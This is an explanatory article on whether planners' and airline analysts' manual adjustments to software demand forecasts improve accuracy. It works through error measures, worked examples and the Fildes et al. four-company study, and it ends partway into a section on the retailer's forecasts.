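# Do human adjustments improve automated demand forecasts? Evidence from airlines and supply chains

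## How a demand forecast is made, adjusted and used

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of a product customers will want to buy in a future period. Manufacturers and retailers use it to decide how much to make, order and stock. Airlines use it to decide how many seats to sell cheaply and how many to keep for people who will pay more. Manufacturers and retailers need a forecast for each SKU (stock keeping unit, an item tracked separately in inventory), and airlines need one for each fare on each flight. Because a large company needs thousands of forecasts, software produces the first version.

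People then change many of the numbers by hand. The software's number is the system forecast, a person's change to it is an adjustment, and the number the company uses, whether or not anyone changed it, is the final forecast. Suppose the system forecast for a brand of orange juice is 1,000 cases next month. A planner, the employee who reviews and adjusts product forecasts, hears that a supermarket chain will put the juice on display and raises the number to 1,200. The adjustment is 200 cases and the final forecast is 1,200.

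Supply-chain companies most commonly produce a forecast with a simple statistical method, and planners then adjust it for what they know about the market, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006).

### Extrapolating past sales

The simple methods have one input, the product's own sales history. A standard one, in use since at least the 1950s, is exponential smoothing. Each period the software compares its last forecast with what customers actually bought and moves the forecast part of the way towards the actual figure:

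new forecast = old forecast + fraction × (actual demand − old forecast)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the fraction is 0.1, the old forecast was 71.7 and the actual figure was 70. The forecast was 1.7 too high, and a tenth of that is 0.17, so the new forecast is 71.5 after rounding.

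In the next few periods of the same example, the formula adjusts the forecast slowly. The actual figures are 75, 75, 74, 78 and 86, while the forecasts for those periods are 71.5, 71.9, 72.2, 72.4 and 73.0. After the 86, the next forecast is still only 74.3.

Part of any forecast error may come from a lasting change in demand, and part is noise, meaning variation that follows no usable pattern and will not repeat. The formula adjusts the forecast by only a fraction of the error because it cannot separate the two within a single period. A fraction of 1 would copy the last period's demand, which forecasters call a naive forecast, and a fraction of 0 would leave the forecast unchanged whatever happened to demand. According to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*, fractions up to about 0.2 typically work well for product demand, because most products have a fairly stable underlying level.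 Forecasters rarely need to choose the fraction themselves, since software can search past data for the one that would have produced the smallest errors.

The formula gives a weighted average of all past demand. With a fraction of 0.1, the latest period has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. Fuller versions add terms for trend and season, so the forecast for ice cream rises every June without manual adjustment. The plain version gives the same number for every future month, which matters because production planners often need forecasts six to eight months ahead to cover their slowest suppliers.

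Even a method this simple can be hard for a planner to beat. *Exponential smoothing* reports that the method did better than 92.5% of the entries in M5, a large forecasting competition whose results appeared in 2022.

The formula cannot account for anything that past sales do not reflect, such as a promotion planned for next month. Forecasters call a known occurrence that moves demand away from its usual pattern a special event. A planner who knows about one when the software has no data on it has private information. The formula also goes wrong after the event. If the forecast is 70, a promotion lifts sales to 170 and the fraction is 0.1, the next forecast is 80, although the promotion has ended and there may be no reason to expect more than 70. Some forecasting software takes promotions as an input, which leaves the planner with less to add.

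### The review

Many companies adjust the forecast during a monthly process called sales and operations planning. *Sales and operations planning*, a chapter of the same textbook, divides it into five steps. First, marketing, operations, finance and sometimes human resources share what they know and agree on common assumptions. Next, they settle promotions, prices and a consensus forecast, which operations then uses to plan stock, production and purchasing. Senior managers can change the results at a preliminary meeting, where finance sometimes has a veto, and top management approves the plans at a final meeting.

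Most adjustments happen in the second step, which practitioners call the demand review. The trade article *Preparing for an Effective Demand Review* (2024) describes it as the point where the statistical forecast is combined with client and market information from sales and marketing. A salesperson might report that a customer is opening new stores, or a marketing manager might provide the dates of a campaign. The consensus becomes the final forecast, which is used to set supplier orders and the sales staff's targets.

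The second use causes trouble. A sales manager has a reason to argue for a low forecast if their target follows it, and for a high one if their bonus falls when shelves are empty. Operations managers, whose pay often depends on keeping costs down, may prefer a low forecast because it means less stock. Managers can make any of these arguments without new information about customers.

Planners also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to meetings. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast and a tendency to optimism. The first reason is odd because exponential smoothing has already responded to the last error. In the NIST series, the forecast was 73.0 and the actual figure was 86, so the software raised its next forecast to 74.3, a change of 0.1 times the error. A planner who sees the error and enters 80 instead raises the forecast by more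 than half of it. That could be right if the planner knows why demand jumped, but otherwise it is a bet that the jump was mostly not noise.

How a company reviews its forecasts can greatly affect their accuracy. *Sales and operations planning* includes a case study by Oliva and Watson (2009) of an electronics manufacturer where sales, operations and finance each made their own forecast and compared them through spreadsheets and hallway conversations. The company set up a separate group for the statistical work, gave all three departments the same assumptions, and averaged their forecasts, with more weight on the departments that had been accurate before. It then allowed changes to the consensus only when data supported them. Accuracy, measured as 100% minus the average percentage error, rose from 50% to almost 90%. The study covers only one company, which changed several things together,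 so it is unclear how much of the gain came from restricting late changes.

### The airline version

An airline faces the same forecasting problem, but it has a fixed number of seats on each flight and cannot sell them after departure. Banerjee, Morton and Akartunalı (2019), in *Passenger Demand Forecasting In Scheduled Transportation*, point out that the airline can never recover the sale of a seat that leaves empty, and that it gives up profit on a seat it sells for less than the passenger would have paid.

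The cheapest fares usually require passengers to book weeks ahead, while many of the people who will pay full fare book close to departure. The airline therefore has to turn away some cheap bookings to keep seats for later, full-fare passengers whose number it can only forecast. Airlines call this revenue management. An analyst supervises the software, as a planner does in a supply chain.

Bacon, a 25-year airline veteran, writes in *Why demand forecasting is a bit like ‘tracking the storm’* that airline forecasting software predicts demand by flight, date and fare level up to 360 days in advance. His example is a single 6 pm departure with 72 passengers expected at $50 to $100, ten at $151 to $180 and two above $275. The software revises the forecast as bookings arrive, perhaps daily. By default it largely ignores sudden blips, much as exponential smoothing does. An analyst who knows that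 the market has changed can set it to react faster, and three to five observations of strong demand could then completely change the forecast.

The software uses the forecasts and fares to calculate booking limits, the largest number of seats the airline will sell at each fare on a flight. The limits are nested, so a passenger paying the full fare can buy any remaining seat, while cheap fares close once they reach their limits. Belobaba (2008), in *Airline Revenue Management*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives a 135-seat example in which the cheapest of six fares starts with a limit of 40 seats. When bookings at the next fare up run ahead of the forecast, the software recalculates the limits and closes the cheapest fare without human intervention. Belobaba estimates that good booking limits and overbooking together raise revenue by 4 to 6%.

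An analyst's adjustment can change how many seats are available at each fare. In a simplified example, a plane has 100 seats and two fares, $400 for late bookers and $150 for early ones. The software forecasts 30 full-fare passengers, so it holds 30 seats for them and sets the booking limit on the cheap fare at 70. The analyst learns that a conference is coming to the destination and raises the full-fare forecast to 40. The software then holds 40 seats, and the booking limit on the cheap fare falls to 60.

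Whether that was a good idea depends on how many full-fare passengers turn up. Assume that enough early bookers want the cheap seats to fill either limit:

| Full-fare passengers who want a seat | Revenue with 30 seats held | Revenue with 40 seats held | Effect of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $22,500 | $21,000 | −$1,500 |
| 34 | $22,500 | $22,600 | +$100 |
| 40 | $22,500 | $25,000 | +$2,500 |

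In the middle row, with 34 passengers, the system forecast of 30 was off by four and the analyst's 40 was off by six. The adjustment made the forecast worse but still earned the airline an extra $100, because an empty seat costs $150 here and a lost full-fare passenger costs $250. If only 50 people had wanted the cheap fare, neither limit would have turned anyone away, and the adjustment would not have changed revenue, whatever its effect on accuracy.

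Real software holds seats for the higher fare as long as the chance of selling the next one, multiplied by that fare, is at least the lower fare. The number held can therefore differ from the forecast. In one of Belobaba's examples the fares are $1,000 and $700, so a seat is worth holding only if the chance of selling it at $1,000 is at least 70%. Expected demand at the higher fare is ten, with a standard deviation of three. The chance of selling an eighth seat is about 75% and of a ninth 63%, so the software holds eight seats. With fares of $400 and $150 the required chance is only 37.5%, and the software would hold slightly more seats than the forecast. As on the simplified flight, if the analyst raises expected demand by ten and the uncertainty stays the same, the number of seats held rises by ten.

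### Two places to step in

The analyst in the example changed the forecast, and the software used it to calculate new limits. The analyst could instead have left the forecast at 30 and set the limit on the cheap fare to 60 directly. This is a decision override, which changes the software's recommendation rather than the forecast. Belobaba lists it as a normal part of such systems, in which analysts can accept or reject the recommended limits.

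Both routes put the same 60 cheap seats on sale that day, but they can lead to different limits later. After an adjustment to the forecast, the optimizer, the part of the software that turns forecasts and fares into limits, still sets the limit. If the airline later cuts the full fare to $250, the optimizer will recalculate the limit from the new fare and the forecast of 40, and may release some seats. A limit that somebody typed in can stay at 60 after the reason for it has gone. Analysts can also count the same news twice, if one raises the forecast for the conference and another, who has also heard about it, sees a limit of 60 and cuts it to 50.

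The distinction exists outside airlines. The orange juice planner can raise the forecast to 1,200 cases, or leave it at 1,000 and order 1,200 anyway. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes retail pricing software whose forecasts analysts can adjust by hand when an unexpected event shifts demand. Managers can also set a different price from the one the software recommends.

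Whichever way a person makes a change, the question is whether it works better than leaving the software alone. People spend a lot of time on these changes, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in the journal version of their 2006 paper, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, so a change that makes no difference wastes that time.

An adjustment is fairly easy to evaluate if the company keeps the system forecast after a planner changes it. Once the month is over, the company can check which forecast was closer to actual demand. If the juice sells 1,150 cases, the system forecast of 1,000 missed by 150 and the final forecast of 1,200 missed by 50, so the adjustment reduced the error by 100 cases. Forecasters call this improvement forecast value added, and it is negative when the adjustment makes the error larger. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) made this comparison for around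 147,000 forecasts in *Forecast value added in demand planning*.

The effect on revenue is harder to measure. The table for the 100-seat flight has a column for each policy only because the flight is invented. A real airline sells its seats once, under one set of limits, and has to estimate what it would have earned under the other set.

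## What an adjustment must do to make a forecast better

Suppose the system forecast for a product is 100 units and a planner raises it to 130. The adjustment reduces the error only if customers want more than 115 units. If they want 116, for example, the system forecast is off by 16 and the adjusted forecast by 14. Under this midpoint rule, the break-even point is always halfway between the two forecasts, whether the planner raises or lowers the number.

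Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, sort adjustments into three types. A wrong-direction adjustment moves the forecast away from actual demand and always makes the error larger. An undershoot goes the right way but stops short, and it always helps. An overshoot goes the right way but too far, and it helps only if demand passes the midpoint. All three can happen to the planner who raised 100 to 130:

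| Actual demand | System forecast misses by | Final forecast misses by | Type of adjustment | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 | Wrong direction | 30 worse |
| 110 | 10 | 20 | Overshoot | 10 worse |
| 120 | 20 | 10 | Overshoot | 10 better |
| 150 | 50 | 20 | Undershoot | 30 better |

Petropoulos and his co-authors also express this as a ratio, the adjustment divided by the gap between actual demand and the system forecast. With demand of 120, the planner added 30 when 20 would have been perfect, so the ratio is 1.5. A perfect adjustment has a ratio of 1, and an adjustment in the wrong direction has a negative ratio. The break-even ratio is 2, which is equivalent to the midpoint rule, so an adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast if it is less than twice the perfect amount.

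An adjustment makes a forecast more accurate only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the system forecast's error. If the system forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, a planner with no information picks the wrong direction half the time. Some of the adjustments in the right direction are too large, so uninformed adjustments make forecasts worse more often than better. Larger uninformed adjustments do harm even more often. For example, raising a forecast of 100 to 110 helps only if demand exceeds 105, while raising it to 130 helps only if demand exceeds 115, which is less likely.

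An adjustment cannot change the error by more than its own size. A planner who raises a forecast from 100 to 102 can reduce or increase the error by at most two units.

### Measuring the error over many forecasts

One month is too little to tell whether a planner is skilled or lucky, so companies average the errors over many forecasts. The averaging method they choose can determine whether the adjustments look helpful. The next table shows invented data for one product over five months. In April the planner expected a promotion that the retailer then cancelled.

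| Month | Actual demand | System forecast | Final forecast | System forecast misses by | Final forecast misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 150 | 190 | 50 (25%) | 10 (5%) |
| February | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| March | 150 | 120 | 135 | 30 (20%) | 15 (10%) |
| April | 20 | 50 | 100 | 30 (150%) | 80 (400%) |
| May | 125 | 100 | 120 | 25 (20%) | 5 (4%) |

The mean absolute error is the average miss in units. The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, so one big miss counts more than several small ones. The percentages in brackets are absolute percentage errors, each miss divided by that month's actual demand. Their average is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, call the most popular measure in practice. The middle percentage, when ranked by size, is the median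 absolute percentage error (MdAPE).

| Measure | System forecast | Final forecast | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 31 | 24 | +7 |
| Mean squared error | 1,065 | 1,370 | −305 |
| MAPE | 47% | 86% | −39 points |
| MdAPE | 20% | 10% | +10 points |

The same five adjustments look good on two measures and bad on the other two because of April. When errors are measured in units, the four good months outweigh April. When errors are squared, April accounts for 6,400 of the final forecast's total of 6,850.

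A relative error divides a forecast's miss by a benchmark's miss for the same month, which avoids both squares and percentages. The benchmark is usually a naive forecast. If it is the system forecast instead, the planner's relative error is 0.2 in January and 2.7 in April. A value below 1 means the adjustment improved the forecast. The relative error can't be calculated for a month when the benchmark is exactly right, because that would mean dividing by zero.

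Forecast value added works with any of these measures. According to Gilliland (2013), who worked for the software company SAS when he wrote *FVA*, a company needs to record the system forecast, the final forecast and the actual figure for every item and period, so 100 items over 52 weeks make 5,200 records. It can work out the naive forecast from past sales. In his example, the MAPE is 50% for the naive forecast, 40% for the software's and 42% after managers have changed it. The software reduced the error by ten percentage points and the managers increased it by two. A company that compared only the naive and final forecasts would see an eight-point improvement and would not notice that the managers had made the forecast worse.

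An average can also hide large differences between items. Gilliland describes an analysis at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where the software's forecasts were five points better than naive ones overall but considerably worse for many items. He also warns that small differences may be due to chance. Poor records can mislead a company too. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for pharmaceutical forecasting software, requires the software to store both the original value and the adjustment, since someone evaluating the forecasts later might otherwise attribute the planner's change to the model.

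### Why percentage errors mislead

In April the planner's miss of 80 units was a 400% error because the product sold only 20. The same miss in January, when it sold 200, would have been a 40% error, although the company would have had the same 80 surplus units. Months with no sales have no percentage error, so analysts have to drop them. In their 2006 study of four companies, Fildes and colleagues excluded items with fewer than 10 units of demand and trimmed the most extreme 2% of the percentage errors. Davydenko and Fildes found that excluding low-demand items did not solve the problem, because the miss was still bigger than the demand in many of the remaining cases.

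Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest average error in units, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE.

This tilts the comparison against planners who raise forecasts. Suppose again that a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 130, and that demand is equally likely to be 100 or 130. In units, the adjustment makes no difference on average, because it removes an error of 30 if demand is 130 and adds an error of 30 if demand is 100. In percentages, it removes an error of 23% (30 out of 130) or adds an error of 30% (30 out of 100), so it looks harmful. If the planner had instead cut the forecast from 130 to 100, the cut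 would look helpful for the same reason.

The median has the opposite weakness, because it can hide large errors. April's error could have been 400% or 4,000%, and the MdAPE would still be 10%. A company that relied on the MdAPE would miss that a planner was slightly better in most months but far worse in a few.

Davydenko and Fildes propose a measure that never divides by demand. For each SKU, the company divides the mean absolute error of the final forecasts by that of the system forecasts. The product in the table scores 24 ÷ 31, or 0.77. The company then averages these ratios over all its SKUs with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root instead of adding and dividing:

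average relative error = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × …)^(1 ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …))

Here r is the ratio for one SKU and n is its number of forecasts. A result of 0.90 means adjustments cut the mean absolute error by 10% on average, and a result above 1 means they increased it.

The geometric mean matters because an ordinary average of ratios gives more weight to increases in error than to equivalent reductions. If planners halve the error on one SKU and double it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests harm, while their geometric mean is 1, which indicates no overall change. Davydenko and Fildes find the same flaw in the mean absolute scaled error, an earlier alternative to MAPE that divides each miss by the average error of naive forecasts.

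They then tried the measures on 4,779 adjusted forecasts from a European maker of household and personal care products. After adjustment, the trimmed MAPE rose from 34.5% to 37.2%, so planners seemed to do harm, but the MdAPE fell from 25% to 20%, so they seemed to help a good deal. The new measure showed a 10% improvement. For upward adjustments alone, the trimmed MAPE rose from 31% to almost 41%, while the new measure showed a 4% improvement. Of all the adjustments, 57% reduced the error. Fildes and his co-authors had already studied this company, so the test adds little new evidence about planners, but it shows that changing the measure alone can reverse the result.

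The new measure has limits too. It treats a forecast that is 20 too high the same as one that is 20 too low, and it doesn't measure profit. It also gives a slow seller as much weight as a bestseller with the same number of forecasts. Any measure based on absolute error can be misleading for products that sell only now and then. According to *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, a chapter in a book on business forecasting, a forecast of zero every time has the lowest average absolute error when at least half the periods have no sales, even though a company that followed it would never stock the product.

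### How much a planner has to know

The midpoint rule applies to one forecast at a time. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) derive a condition for a whole set of adjustments in the web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a paper on a field experiment in which adjustments raised a spare parts retailer's profit by 4.92%. Their derivation uses variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their average.

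Write e for the system forecast's error, here the forecast minus actual demand, and a for the adjustment. The final forecast's error is e + a, and its variance is:

variance of (e + a) = variance of e + variance of a + 2 × covariance of e and a

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is negative here if the planner tends to raise the forecasts that are too low and cut the ones that are too high. The first term on the right is the variance the company would have had without the planner. Adjustments reduce it only if the other two terms add up to less than zero:

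covariance of e and a < −½ × variance of a

Adjustments that differ from one another always add some variance of their own, and the planner's knowledge has to remove more than that.

If a system forecast is 20 too low in four months and 20 too high in another four, the variance of its error is 400. A planner then moves each forecast by 10, and these adjustments have a variance of 100. With no private information, the planner picks the right direction in half of each group. The covariance between the adjustments and the system's errors is therefore zero, and the variance of the final error is 500, a quarter higher than before.

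If the planner now has enough private information to be right in six of the eight months, three in each group, the covariance is −100, which is below the threshold of −50. The variance falls to 400 + 100 − 200 = 300. Calculating it directly from the misses gives the same result, since six are now 10 units and two are 30, and their squares average 300.

A planner who is right 60% of the time has some useful information, but the covariance is then only −40, and the variance of the forecast error rises to 420. The planner would have to be right 62.5% of the time to break even. Kesavan and his co-authors also conclude from the formula that managers with private information may still reduce accuracy. At the retailer they studied, the merchants' adjustments did improve the forecast. The adjustments had a variance of 2,361, so their covariance with the system's error had to be below about −1,181,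 and it was −2,065.

Larger adjustments need a stronger link to the system's error. This is easier to see with the correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The condition becomes:

correlation of e and a < −½ × (standard deviation of a ÷ standard deviation of e)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 20 for the system's error in the example. For adjustments of different sizes, the planner must do better than these figures:

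| Size of each adjustment | Break-even correlation | Break-even share of correct directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.125 | 56.25% |
| 10 | −0.25 | 62.5% |
| 20 | −0.5 | 75% |
| 30 | −0.75 | 87.5% |
| 40 | −1 | 100% |

With adjustments of 40, twice the system's error, a planner who always picks the right direction only matches the system's accuracy. The planner who was right in six months out of eight cut the variance from 400 to 300 with adjustments of 10. If that planner had made adjustments of 20 in the same directions, six forecasts would have been perfect, two would have missed by 40, and the variance would have stayed at 400.

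*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews a study of five companies in which Blattberg and Hoch (1990) calculated that managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variance that the statistical model left unexplained. That share corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of 0.5, the same as for the planner who was right six times out of eight. Adjustments with that correlation would cut the unexplained variance by a quarter if they were the best size, and would not cut it at all if they were twice that size. The figure is only a rough guide, because Blattberg and Hoch studied combining managers' forecasts with the model's, not managers adjusting the model's forecasts.

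Size alone cannot explain the common finding that large adjustments help and small ones do not. When adjustments contain no information, doubling their size quadruples the variance they add. If large adjustments do better in practice, the most obvious explanation is that they contain more information. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners, suggests that a large adjustment takes some courage, so planners probably make one only when they have a very good reason.

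The size of the system forecast's error when the planner adjusts it also matters. If a promotion makes the forecast miss by 80 instead of 20, an adjustment of 40 needs a correlation of only −0.25, the same as an adjustment of 10 in an ordinary month. A planner who knows which months have promotions can therefore safely make much larger adjustments in those months.

### Correcting a bias without any news

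The covariance condition leaves out one way to improve a forecast, which is to correct its average error. Variance measures the spread of errors around their average, so it does not include the average error. The mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the average error. Suppose the system forecast is 10 units too low on average and its errors have a variance of 400. A planner who adds 10 every month reduces the mean squared error from 500 to 400 without knowing anything about the month ahead.

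For this reason, Kesavan and his co-authors warn that better accuracy does not prove that managers have private information. The managers may just have noticed that the software's forecasts are usually too low. This effect was small at the retailer, because the merchants' average adjustment was 0.32.

A company does not need a person to remove a steady bias. *Human judgment*, a chapter of the textbook that also covers sales and operations planning, describes a method known as Theil's correction. The forecaster fits a straight line through past forecasts and past demand, then passes each new forecast through it:

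corrected forecast = constant + slope × forecast

With a constant of 10 and a slope of 1, the formula makes the same adjustment as the planner. A different slope can correct what Fildes, Goodwin and their co-authors call regression bias, in which forecasts fail to track demand. They may, for example, be too high when demand is low and too low when it is high. The chapter recommends the method for people's forecasts, but the arithmetic is the same for software forecasts. It also warns that the causes of a bias can change over time, and that forecasters who know about the correction may try to outsmart it.

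A company can therefore test its planners more strictly by comparing their final forecasts with the corrected system forecasts instead of the raw ones. If the planners' advantage disappears, they were correcting a bias that a formula could have removed.

### Which forecasts planners choose to adjust

Planners rarely adjust every forecast. In the study of four companies, they changed 92% of the forecasts at a food manufacturer but only 8% in one of a retailer's two product groups. Research by Mathews and Diamantopoulos, cited by Petropoulos and colleagues, found that forecasters were more likely to adjust the forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors.

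It is sensible for planners to adjust mainly the items that are hard to predict, but this can make good planners look bad. Suppose a company has 100 items. Planners leave 80 of the forecasts alone, and those miss by 10 units on average. The other 20 items are hard to predict. Their system forecasts would have missed by 50 units on average, and the planners reduce that to 35. A manager who compares adjusted items with unadjusted ones sees errors of 35 against 10 and may conclude that the planners are doing damage. But the planners have reduced the company's average error from 18 to 15. The right comparison is between the errors of the adjusted forecast and the system forecast for the same item.

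The selection can also have the opposite effect. Many companies review their key products first. If those products have steady sales, the adjusted items will have small errors even when every adjustment made the error slightly larger.

Comparing each item's final forecast with its system forecast does not show what would happen if planners adjusted the items they now leave alone, since they may have no information about those. The comparison can also mislead when the adjustment affects recorded sales. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that recorded sales can fall short of demand when stock runs out. Suppose a planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 70, the company stocks 70, and customers want 100. Recorded sales are 70, so the final forecast looks perfect and the system forecast looks 30 too high. Unless the company marks that month as a stockout, its forecast value added will show an improvement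 of 30 units, even though the cut lost the company 30 sales.

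## The four-company study of small and large adjustments

The claim that small adjustments hurt forecasts and large ones help comes mainly from a study of four supply-chain companies based in Britain. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos first described the study in a 2006 working paper, which gives the most detailed figures. Fildes and Goodwin published *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a version for practitioners, in 2007, and the peer-reviewed article followed in 2009.

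In their 2009 article, Fildes and colleagues report that adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to bring bigger improvements, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering one, and planners adjusted in the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast.

Little comparable evidence existed at the time. The working paper mentions only four earlier studies of adjustments to forecasts for individual products, all from one company. The journal printed the 2009 article with short commentaries by Sanders, Flores and Önkal, each titled *Comments on "Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments"*. The study's four researchers answered in *Reply to Commentaries by Flores, Önkal and Sanders*.

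### The companies and their forecasts

Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a national retailer that forecast weekly. For each forecast the researchers collected the system forecast, the final forecast and the actual figure. The working paper gives these totals:

| Company | Forecasts | Products | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
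| Food | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |
| Total | 66,068 | 1,536 | 19% |

The retailer supplied 84% of the 66,000 forecasts but adjusted only about one in ten of them. Across the whole data set, the companies adjusted about 12,900 forecasts, or 19%. The manufacturers made 7,405 of these adjustments and the retailer made 5,458. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* states that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, but that is close to the manufacturers' rate.

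The companies generally produced forecasts with software, which usually ran a variant of exponential smoothing, and then reviewed them in a meeting. The pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. The retailer had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Promotions were the most important reason for adjustments at every company except the pharmaceutical one. All the forecasters interviewed said that accuracy was one of their aims and that senior managers did not change the forecasts afterwards.

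The researchers studied only forecasts for the next month or week. Their results may not apply to the forecasts production planners need six to eight months ahead, when they are less likely to know which promotions will take place.

Most adjustments at the manufacturers were fairly small. The median increase was 20% of the system forecast and the median cut was 14%. The mean increase was much larger, at 58%, because a few increases were very large, whereas cuts cannot exceed 100%. The retailer's forecasters made bigger changes, with a median increase of 33% and a median cut of 27%.

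### How often the direction was right

To compare small and large adjustments, Fildes and colleagues expressed each one as a percentage of the system forecast and split them at the median, separately for each company and each direction. "Small" therefore means the smaller half, which at a typical manufacturer includes increases of almost 20%. The working paper then gives the share of adjustments that went in the right direction:

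| Adjustment | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, forecast cut | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, forecast cut | 77% | 82% |

Larger adjustments went in the right direction more often in every row. Whether an adjustment raised or cut the forecast mattered about as much as its size. The retailer's small cuts, for example, went in the right direction more often than any company's large increases, while its small increases did so less than half the time.

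The working paper also counts how many adjustments went in the wrong direction, overshot or undershot:

| Adjustment | Wrong direction | Overshoot | Undershoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 34.4% | 32.0% | 33.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast cut | 28.3% | 25.2% | 46.5% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 50.6% | 32.4% | 17.0% |
| Retailer, forecast cut | 20.5% | 33.2% | 46.3% |

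Undershoots always reduce the error and adjustments in the wrong direction always increase it, but overshoots can do either. At the manufacturers, the median overshoot reduced the error slightly, so a little over half of the overshoots helped. Adding those to the undershoots suggests that planners improved the forecast about half the time when they raised it and about 60% of the time when they cut it. At the retailer, the median overshoot among upward adjustments increased the error by 16 percentage points, so at most about a third of all its upward adjustments can have helped.

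The researchers concluded that planners who adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction had misread the information, rather than mistimed its effect. A planner might mistime an effect by raising the May forecast for a promotion whose effect arrives in June. If timing were the cause, the next adjustment for the same product should rarely be wrong too. But after a manufacturer's planner chose the wrong direction, 33.0% of adjustments in the next period were also wrong, compared with 31.6% of all the manufacturers' adjustments. Among increases that followed a mistake, 43.3% were wrong.

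### Errors before and after adjustment

The next table gives the working paper's percentage errors both as a mean (MAPE) and as a median (MdAPE):

| Adjustment | MAPE, system forecast | MAPE, final forecast | MdAPE, system forecast | MdAPE, final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast cut | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
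| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast cut | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Cutting a forecast improved accuracy for both the retailer and the manufacturers, whether measured by MAPE or MdAPE. Raising a forecast reduced the retailer's accuracy on both measures. For the manufacturers, it made the MAPE ten points worse but the MdAPE almost three points better.

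The disagreement arises because a minority of increases made forecasts much worse. When a manufacturer's planner raised a forecast that should have come down, the percentage error grew by 44 points on average and by 22 points at the median. These cases outweigh many modest improvements in the average but barely affect the median.

Percentage errors also make upward adjustments look worse than they are. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, measured this effect with data from a consumer goods company. The data span March 2004 to December 2005, the same dates as the household products maker's, so the two companies may be the same. Raising forecasts left the trimmed MAPE unchanged at 26%. On a measure that compares errors in units, product by product, the same increases reduced the error by about 12%, while lowering forecasts reduced it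 by about 20%.

The manufacturers' increases were therefore probably less harmful than the working paper's MAPE implies, though still less useful than their cuts. This conclusion does not extend to the retailer's increases, which doubled the median error as well.

Across the manufacturers' increases and cuts together, adjustment reduced the MAPE from 37.3% to 33.6%. This matches the improvement of 3.6 percentage points that *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* gives for the companies other than the retailer. The same article claims that the improvement would have been more than 20 points if planners had only been allowed to cut forecasts. The working paper's figures suggest that 20 points is the gain on the cut forecasts alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain is about nine points, part of which comes from the exaggeration in percentage errors.

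### The upward bias

Planners at the manufacturers were good at spotting which forecasts were too low, but they raised them too far. The median for the forecasts they raised went from 9.8% below demand to 9.4% above it, a bias almost as large in the other direction. Their cuts worked much better. The median for the forecasts they cut went from 14.0% above demand to 2.2% below it.

The retailer's forecasters did a poor job of choosing which forecasts to raise. The system forecasts they raised had a median error of zero, and after the increase the median forecast was 39.2% too high.

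Fildes and his co-authors also checked the bias by fitting a line through the final forecasts and actual demand, after removing the most extreme cases. If forecasts move in step with demand, a forecast that is 100 units higher should go with demand that is 100 units higher. For forecasts that planners had raised, demand was about 94 units higher at the pharmaceutical company, 87 at the food company, 75 at the household products company, and 71 and 60 in the retailer's two product groups. For forecasts that planners had cut, the figure was between 81 and 96 at every company. Planners therefore overreacted somewhat at every company, most strongly when they raised forecasts and least at the pharmaceutical company.

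The usual explanation is optimism. Marketing and sales staff are enthusiastic about their promotions, and planners who hear about a promotion from them tend to share their expectations. People forecasting bad news may have no such reason to exaggerate. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't test it directly. Two of the four companies also had other reasons to forecast high. The pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast too much rather than too little, and the retailer's forecasters were often not forecasting demand.

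### What the retailer was forecasting

The retailer's increases were large and were the most damaging adjustments in the study. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, 83% of these increases were too large or in the wrong direction.

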